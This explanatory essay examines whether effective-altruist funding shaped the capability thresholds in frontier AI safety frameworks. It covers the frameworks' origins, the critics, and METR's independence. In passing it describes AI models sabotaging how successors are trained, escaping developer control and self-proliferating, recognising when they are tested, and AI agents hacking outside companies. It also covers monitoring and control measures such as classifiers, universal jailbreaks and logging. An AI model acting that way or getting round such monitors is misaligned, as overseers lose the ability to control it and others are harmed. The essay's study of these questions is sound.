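# Did Effective-Altruist Funding Shape the Capability Thresholds for Frontier AI?

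## What are capability thresholds, and who are the effective altruists?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI model's developer says the model needs stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers publish their thresholds and the corresponding safeguards in a safety framework. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December. Most thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or autonomy, which means a model acting or doing research without human direction.

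The origin of these thresholds has become a political question. Trump adviser David Sacks, venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others say that fears of this kind come from a network that depends on money from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The donor they mainly have in mind is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

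### The if-then rule

A safety framework is essentially a rule that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave an early account of the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. One of its examples was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. The developer would have to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help, and that nobody could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had them could run the model without the developer's restrictions. If the developer couldn't stop users from getting the help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even by its own staff. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would have to secure them as well as it could and build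 no more models of that kind until its security improved.

METR hoped this approach would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only when tests found something dangerous. The approach works if the tests are accurate, as METR itself said. Someone must also choose which abilities to test for and where to set the thresholds, and testing can't settle those choices. If donors influenced the thresholds, they most likely did so through these choices.

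Anthropic, at least, has since loosened the "must" in the rule. Its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not get adequate safeguards ready before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It contains a table that lists each threshold with Anthropic's own plans and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, for example when it has a clear lead with a very capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic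 risk is contained.

OpenAI has stayed closer to the plain if-then form. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds at two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have reduced the risk far enough. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. The company was still using both levels in August 2026.

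### One threshold, from wording to safeguard

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is a good example because every stage of it has happened. Under the current wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, such a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic background. Anthropic calls this level CB-1.

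Whether an AI model can "significantly help" someone cause harm depends on what that person could do without it. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with other tools, such as a search engine. A controlled trial can measure this directly, and Anthropic ran one in 2025. *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the set-up. It is part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI risk. Participants came from two contracting firms, in groups of eight to ten, and had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group had those plus Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps. The difference between the groups' scores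 is the estimate of uplift.

Groups this small leave a lot of room for chance, and a plan on paper is some way from a weapon. The current policy also sets no score for the threshold, so Anthropic judges from the evidence whether a model has crossed it. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models gave uplift to people with basic science backgrounds. Anthropic called the step precautionary, since no one had yet shown that a model had crossed the threshold. It went further in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released with those models in September 2026, where it judged that the model does have CB-1 abilities.

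The main safeguard is a layer of classifiers, programs that check users' queries and the model's answers and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic also has access controls for trusted users, pays outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, and has security measures against theft. It now releases one model under two names. Fable, for the general public, has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, which vetted organisations can apply for, has looser ones. At the June launch, queries on restricted topics went to a weaker model instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic admitted that some of the flagged queries would be harmless.

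A safeguard included in a policy is not always running. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its blocking classifiers were not active on contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### How a threshold comes out of a threat model

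Each threshold is based on a threat model, which describes step by step who could use an AI model to cause a particular harm and how, or how the model itself could cause it. The developer identifies the step where people fail today and sets the threshold at the point where a model could help them complete it.

The reasoning behind CB-1 is roughly that the need for expertise limits how many people can build a dangerous bioweapon. METR wrote in 2023 that someone with enough biology expertise could probably already build one. A model that supplies that expertise to anyone with a science degree removes the limit, so the threshold is set at that capability.

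Anthropic has a higher threshold, CB-2, for novel weapons. It assumes a different actor, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes that is trying to make something that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. Such a team has ordinary expertise but lacks one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and a model crosses CB-2 if it can stand in for that person. As evidence that such sophisticated actors exist, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, in which the agencies judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

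The safeguards follow from the same reasoning. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at that level was large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets round the safeguards for nearly any request) than through theft. For CB-2, where the adversary has money and skill, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect model weights to roughly "RAND SL4". RAND is a large American non-profit research organisation that began as a US Air Force project in the 1940s and still does much of its work for the government. In 2024 its researchers defined five security levels for model weights. The fourth, SL4, should stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND has also studied AI and biological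 weapons, and has received grants from Open Philanthropy.

OpenAI sets a threshold for a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Much depends on the judgment that a risk is plausible, because an error at any step of the threat model carries over to the threshold. For example, if amateurs are held back mainly by a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, a trial that grades written plans could show large uplift even though the actual danger had hardly changed.

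Even with a sound threat model, deciding whether an AI model has crossed a threshold takes judgement. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the documentation of each major AI release, examined the tests for CB-2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In one exercise, no team using Claude Mythos 5.2 had produced a report that scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of the threshold, but called such assessments "a function of vibes" and wanted to know what number would have triggered it. Anthropic (2026) had similarly conceded that February that ruling out a threshold for automated AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

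### Cyber and autonomy thresholds

A model reaches a cyber threshold when it can do what now takes skilled hackers, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems and using them to break in. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a new model had reached its Critical level for cyber. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its current policy, though it restricts what Fable will do in cybersecurity.

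Autonomy thresholds are a looser group. METR's early version concerned a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. Such a model might act as a computer worm that nobody could easily shut down. Anthropic's current policy has two autonomy thresholds. One is for AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage, for instance by manipulating how a company trains their successors. The other is for automated research, because if AI takes over AI research, every other danger could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for it.

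A developer can reach Anthropic's automated-research threshold in either of two ways. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or AI progress could run at double the normal rate, with two years' progress in one, plausibly in large part because of automation, and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Each year's gain multiplies the last. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company moving at double speed would see an 81-fold gain in a single year.

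On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had reached this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, places that model below the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. But outsiders have not seen enough of the forecasts to check them. The planned safeguards include logging all critical AI-development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems.

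### The movement, the grantmaker and the testers

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Part of the movement came to prioritize catastrophic risks, including AI, and many adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

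Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell Labs and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Its major causes include global health, animal welfare and AI. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the EA label has "a lot of baggage" but that the goal of helping others through reason and evidence remains central. He said Coefficient still funds much of the movement's infrastructure. He recalled that the original case for working on AI was a low probability of a really big outcome.

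METR, which took that name in December 2023, now also reviews developers' own claims about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the automated-research threshold. Zinner reports that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. METR depends on the companies for access, and they can limit what it publishes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the testers non-public data and then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

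### Frameworks in law

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in publishing frameworks. Many did so after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but they no longer entirely are. GovAI describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

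California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Developers choose their own thresholds, but the legislature defined the catastrophic risks that a framework must address, and they are familiar ones: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks by models without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which closely resembles the Californian law, in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025, and those that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to write a framework. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for further AI legislation in *We Must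 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

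## What do Sacks, Andreessen and other critics claim?

David Sacks, Marc Andreessen and the Trump officials who took up the argument in 2026 rarely discuss capability thresholds. They attack warnings about bioweapons and runaway AI, the non-profits that spread those warnings, and the regulation that might follow. In their best-known statements, they don't mention thresholds or safety frameworks, so anyone who cites those statements against the thresholds has to supply part of the argument.

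### Sacks and the "feeder"

At the end of May 2025, Sacks was President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency and one of the four investors who host the All-In podcast. The hosts began the episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside* with a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could push unemployment to 10–20%. Sacks saw this as an attempt to grab headlines. He said Anthropic had a habit of presenting legitimate concerns in their most sensational form.

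His main example was something Anthropic had once shown, supposedly an answer from Claude that a bioterrorist could use. By Sacks's account, this caught the interest of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and led to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. "It turns out that that particular output was discredited," he said, without identifying the output or saying who had discredited it. He complained that Anthropic had made the threat look imminent, but he didn't rule out that AI might one day help someone make a bioweapon.

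Sacks called Open Philanthropy the "feeder" for many organisations that were "almost different fronts" for one ideology. He pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, who set up Open Philanthropy for Dustin Moskovitz, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, a co-founder of Anthropic. Several of President Biden's AI staff had also gone to work at Anthropic, including Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director of the government's AI Safety Institute. Sacks said the three main nodes on a map of these people would be the effective altruism movement, the Biden administration and Anthropic.

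A marriage and some job moves show that these people know each other well, but not what Open Philanthropy's grants bought. Sacks claimed the grants bought "global compute governance", meaning national and then international control of the computing power that AI needs. As evidence he cited Biden's executive order on AI, a rule that limited who could have chips by requiring licences for their sale around the world, and the AI Safety Institute. All three are government measures. Sacks didn't discuss the thresholds that companies set for their own models.

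He also conceded that AI might grow into a superintelligence beyond human control, and said he thought about this all the time. But he put the chance of China winning the AI race at perhaps 30% and the chance of losing control much lower, and he objected to policies that treated the smaller risk as the only one. He worried most about a government using AI to control its citizens. He said he was bringing up the funding because many Republicans didn't realise "where the ideology is really coming from and who's funding it".

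Another host of the podcast, Chamath Palihapitiya, offered a different theory from Sacks's, suggesting that Anthropic's warnings tended to coincide with its fundraising. Sacks replied that he thought the company's people believed the warnings all the time, though they might time their press releases. By that October, Sacks was stressing the commercial motive himself. He accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Clark was frightening people so that the government would write rules to suit Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this a convenient line for Anthropic's opponents and judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". In early November, Andreessen's firm, a16z, promoted its interview *David Sacks* (2025) by promising it would expose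 a "regulatory capture playbook" pushed by certain AI companies.

The two theories would lead to different thresholds. Donors who sincerely feared a catastrophe would want thresholds that could stop any developer, including Anthropic, while a company trying to capture its regulator would prefer thresholds that it could tolerate but its rivals couldn't.

A week after that interview, Sacks again criticized the donors in a post on X, blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", Fortune reported (Roytburg, 2025). He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money". But the two countries differ in many other ways that could affect opinion of AI, including press freedom and recent economic growth, so the poll alone can't show whether donors caused the gap.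 Sacks later left his White House job and started a political fundraising committee for AI. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he was still using the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex".

### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen had made a similar argument in June 2023, three months before Anthropic published the first safety framework, in an essay on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He argued that there was a moral panic about AI, and used an idea from economics called "Baptists and bootleggers" to explain who was behind it.

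The name "Baptists and bootleggers" comes from America's restrictions on alcohol. Baptists supported the restrictions because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because a ban on legal sales left the market to them. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers want regulation that protects them from competition. He compared this with banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, when reformers wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks but, in his telling, the big banks co-opted the new law and grew larger.

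Andreessen also wrote that some of the apparent Baptists are bootleggers. He said universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay people to attack AI, and anyone who takes a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. This stretches the original idea quite a bit, because a bootlegger profits from the ban itself, while a researcher's grant depends on the donor staying worried, whether or not any rule passes. That might tempt the researcher to exaggerate the danger, but it gives no reason to favour rules that shut out competitors.

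The only donor Andreessen named was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud. The essay doesn't mention Open Philanthropy. Andreessen also warned that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and he assessed five supposed risks of AI on their merits. He rejected the claims that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, cause mass unemployment or produce crippling inequality, but accepted that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm.

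Biological and cyber thresholds mostly deal with that fifth risk. Andreessen disagreed with the proposed remedy, writing that making a bioweapon and hacking the Pentagon are already crimes, so governments should enforce the law and use AI to strengthen their defences. His attack on motives mainly targeted people who think AI itself will turn on humanity, a fear much closer to the autonomy thresholds. He called their position unscientific and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He also asked what would falsify it and how anyone would know when AI was entering a danger zone.

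Those are good questions, and a capability threshold is one attempt to answer them. The more precisely the developer defines the ability, the better the answer. Zvi Mowshowitz made much the same complaint as Andreessen when he asked what score would have put a Claude model over the threshold for novel weapons, although Mowshowitz takes the danger far more seriously.

### Weiss-Blatt's map

Much of Sacks's material came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years charting the groups that warn about AI. The podcast hosts showed one of her diagrams on screen, and Sacks read out her main conclusions, which were that the organisations were redundant, used near-identical talking points, shared the same people under different titles and had the same source of funds. Roytburg reports that the diagram covers hundreds of groups. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a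 handful of donors, chiefly Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She puts their combined spending at more than $1 billion and names Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor. She concludes that the network is "top down" and not a grassroots movement.

Weiss-Blatt also makes a historical argument in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement, declared AI the world's most pressing problem. People who had joined to fight global poverty found the movement increasingly focused on AI.

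A map like this can show who paid whom, but outsiders can't tell whether a group changed its views to get a grant or got the grant because a donor already liked its views.

Politico had made a narrower case in autumn 2023. It reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $10 million to study biosecurity, and noted the close overlap with fears about AI and bioweapons. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) reproduced the passage. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend the money. That September he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's directors. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* went further and concluded that money from Open Philanthropy and similar groups had given the effective altruism movement significant leverage over Washington's debate on AI and biosecurity.

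Some of the people worried about this were AI researchers with no interest in lighter regulation. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that a focus on speculative catastrophes would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and other harms AI was already causing. Her criticism is about which dangers got attention, so it could apply to the choice of thresholds even if every threshold described a real danger.

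### The attacks of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the charge became part of the government's public messaging. Amodei and other AI executives had called for slower development after AI agents hacked several outside companies. On 14 September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a hoax", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Forlini reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military.

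That week, an account with links to the department also posted a picture of Trump, fist raised, with the caption that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. A memo by one of Trump's political advisers then circulated in the White House. In it, the adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and called the Amodeis' connections "The Anthropic knot", according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser also accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a dig at its interest in animal welfare.

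These statements are mostly about the movement's character and politics, with very little about biology, hacking or what AI models can do. Forlini attributes this to opponents of regulation using the culture war to discredit public anxiety about AI before it could turn into legislation.

Other writers criticised the campaign for a slowdown. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that a researcher's widely publicised resignation from Anthropic was part of an organised media strategy, though Goertzel, himself an AI researcher, thought the man's fears were sincere. In October a student newspaper, the Stanford Review, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which alleged a premeditated effort behind an open letter from AI company employees. Two non-profits had helped organise the letter, and Wang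 traced their leaders' past jobs, donations and funders to effective altruism. These links are fair evidence of who organised the letter, but weaker evidence of why some 1,300 employees signed it.

The criticisms of METR bear most directly on the thresholds, because METR wrote one of the earliest accounts of how thresholds should work. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that, as the White House and AI companies looked for outside evaluators, critics singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism and to the companies they would be checking. One lead investigator of a security incident at OpenAI was married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Kevin Bass (2026) alleged on X that METR depended financially on Anthropic's success because Moskovitz's foundation held billions of dollars of Anthropic stock.

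Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, made a stronger case from METR's own disclosures. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thought that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR.

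Not all of these critics belong to Trump's camp. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, looked at twelve organisations that had joined to promote independent testing and found that many had grown with effective-altruist funding and shared board members and advisers. Bak-Coleman also dismissed predictions of human extinction as "crank claims". Williams (2026), by contrast, argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. If that is right, people from the movement would be more likely to write thresholds that are too weak than too strict, so critics can cite the same personal ties to support either suspicion.

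### Four claims in one

Applied to the thresholds, the critics' charge consists of four claims: that effective-altruist donors funded AI safety groups, that people they funded wrote the thresholds, that the money changed the thresholds, and that the thresholds are therefore unsound. The critics have focused on the funding and mostly just implied the rest.

Sacks, Weiss-Blatt, Politico, Bass, Bak-Coleman and Wang all say that effective-altruist money funded AI safety work, and Open Philanthropy publicly describes itself as a funder of such work. Andreessen makes this claim only in general terms, about salaries and grants.

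None of these critics says outright that the recipients wrote the thresholds. The complaints about METR come nearest, but they concern its fitness to judge AI companies today, not its work on the first frameworks. A better lead comes from lukeprog, an Open Philanthropy staff member, who in *lukeprog's quick takes* listed company RSPs among the most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks and credited them to "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". That suggests a long effort by a fairly small group, though lukeprog doesn't say which of those people had grants.

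Most claims that the money had an effect concern public opinion and politics. Sacks says it turned Americans against AI, and Politico says it bought influence in Washington. Bass argues that METR has a reason to go easy on Anthropic if METR's funders grow richer as the company does. That incentive could affect the thresholds. Andreessen wrote that statements from people who are "paid to be doomers" should be "processed appropriately", which amounts to telling readers to discount them. None of these critics compares what the recipients wrote with what they would probably have written without the money.

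Sacks and Andreessen, the two best-known critics, call the fears unsound for reasons that don't depend on funding. Sacks says the evidence for Anthropic's bioweapon warning collapsed, and Andreessen says nobody has given a way to test the idea that AI will turn on people. Trump goes further and calls the whole danger a hoax. Bass does argue from the funding, but he concludes only that METR can't be trusted to give independent assessments, which doesn't show that its assessments are wrong.

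### How the other side replied

Open Philanthropy didn't dispute the grants. Its spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks". The spokesperson said leaders across the political spectrum shared this view, and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. This response defends the cause but doesn't address how much influence the grants had. The organisation, by then called Coefficient Giving, declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer asked in 2026.

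Anthropic's leaders have rejected the effective-altruist label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't "identify with that terminology", and Dario Amodei has said in interviews that he isn't a member of the movement, Curi and Caputo report. But Scribner notes that Time magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among the company's early staff and funders. People can also share a movement's ideas and take its money without using its name. METR's answer is also incomplete. It says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, but Bass's allegation is about a donor who owns shares in one.

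Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a well-known newsletter on effective altruism, disputed the critics' reasoning. AI developers themselves see a few per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction, he told Roytburg, and the fact that some wealthy people agree "isn't an argument against it". He also thought the network Weiss-Blatt described was "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks claimed, since groups can use similar language without coordinating.

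He also responded to Sacks's poll, saying that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. That is a decent reply to the claim that donors bought public opinion, but it is now dated. Forlini cites a 2026 poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. And if the public in 2025 mostly feared cheating and unemployment, public demand doesn't explain why companies had chosen bioweapons and self-directed AI for their thresholds two years earlier.

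The longest reply came from Mowshowitz, who went through the podcast point by point in June 2025 and called much of it "Obvious Nonsense". He noted that AI companies and investors, including Andreessen's firm, spend far more on lobbying than everyone worried about AI put together. He also accused the hosts of lumping together people who fear unemployment and people who fear extinction, which he said are mostly separate groups. He said Anthropic had recruited Republicans as well as Biden's staff, and that it had been playing down the risk of extinction in public, which would be a strange way to raise money through fear.

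Mowshowitz added that neither Open Philanthropy nor Anthropic wanted a pause in AI development, and that Amodei thought one would be unwise. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but he has been calling for slower development since September 2026, so Anthropic is now closer to the policy Sacks feared. Mowshowitz disagreed with Sacks much more about motives and coordination than about who had funded what. He also noticed how much they agreed on. The hosts had said several times that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and Mowshowitz offered to discuss this on the podcast.

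## Who wrote the documents that introduced the thresholds?

Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set most of the specific thresholds, usually in documents that no individual signed. The idea of tying safeguards to thresholds came largely from outside the companies. Holden Karnofsky, then an executive at Open Philanthropy, helped develop and promote it. On the podcast, Sacks discussed Karnofsky's marriage but not this work, which is much better evidence for Sacks's case.

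### A list of dangerous abilities, May 2023

The earliest document is a research paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, in which Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should test their models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, and use the results to decide whether to train, release or lock down a model. Thirteen of the 21 authors worked for AI companies: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, and Jack Clark at Anthropic. The other eight came from universities and non-profits. They included the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, two researchers from GovAI, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's testing team, ARC Evals, later became METR.

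The paper's main contribution was a table of nine dangerous capabilities, four of which cover most of what today's thresholds are about. "Weapons acquisition" included giving someone usable instructions for a bioweapon. "Cyber-offense" meant finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems. A model capable of "self-proliferation" could escape its developer's control, earn money and rent computers to run more AI systems. "AI development" meant building new AI systems, or making the people who build them much more productive. The other five were deception, persuasion, political strategy, long-term planning and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it.

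Shevlane and colleagues wanted worrying results to delay or stop a training run, but they didn't set a level at which this should happen. Instead, their rule of thumb was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that the model itself pursued harmful ends. Extreme harm meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

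The authors deliberately left out some other harms, including the damage a model does by performing an important job badly, which they thought existing tests could mostly deal with. On this point they cited work by Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who later worried that lawmakers were neglecting such harms. Anthropic's first policy similarly covered only catastrophes and left bias, misinformation and privacy to the company's other work. The narrow focus that Raji disliked was therefore there from the start, in a paper whose authors mostly worked for AI companies.

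### The White House commitments, July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce a set of voluntary promises. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Associated Press reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that Biden's administration had "brokered" the deal.

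The text of the promises, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has no named author. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders probe their most powerful new models, with particular attention to five areas:

- whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop or use
- whether it can help find and exploit security flaws
- what it can do with tools, including control of physical systems
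- whether it can copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

They also agreed to guard the weights of unreleased models. The promises contained no thresholds, and the companies didn't commit to do anything in particular if a test went badly.

Still, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had agreed to test for bioweapons, hacking and self-replication two months before METR and Anthropic published their September documents. The choice of dangers had support well beyond the effective-altruist network. But it wasn't an independent choice, since the list overlaps heavily with the table in the May paper, which researchers at three of the seven companies had helped write.

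The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes one way the donors' ideas could have reached the White House. Jason Matheny, now RAND's chief executive, held senior posts there between March 2021 and June 2022. Records the newspaper obtained show that he brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University centre to help write AI policy. Matheny had founded the centre, and Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all its money. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university.

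Buchanan told the Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The article connects him with the restriction on chip exports to China, but it contains no evidence that he worked on the July commitments. The newspaper also conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them.

### Karnofsky's work on safety standards

In February 2023 Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy jointly with Alexander Berger, announced a leave of absence from 8 March to work directly on AI safety. Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he wanted to try safety standards first. These were written expectations that AI labs wouldn't build or release systems that a systematic set of tests had shown to be too dangerous. Companies would enforce the standards on themselves at first, and governments might enforce them later.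 ARC and others had already started this work, and he hoped to help them develop standards that the major labs would probably sign on to.

Karnofsky was still an Open Philanthropy employee when his leave began. On 27 July he stepped down as co-CEO but stayed on as Director of AI Strategy, working only on AI, as he explained in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023). He was therefore a senior member of Open Philanthropy's staff when METR and Anthropic published their documents in September. A month later, in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he wrote that he had spent much of the past few months helping to get responsible scaling policies adopted. He presented the views in that post as his own, not Open Philanthropy's.

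This could fairly be described as one man's career change. Karnofsky and the other leaders had been discussing how the organisation could run without him since 2018, and he expected to leave if he took up the safety work full-time. But Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, knew about the plan and liked it. He replied publicly to the February announcement that he was "excited and frankly somewhat relieved", because Karnofsky's knowledge was in short supply and Karnofsky could now apply it more directly. The reply shows that Moskovitz wanted the work to happen, but not that he had any say in what the thresholds should be.

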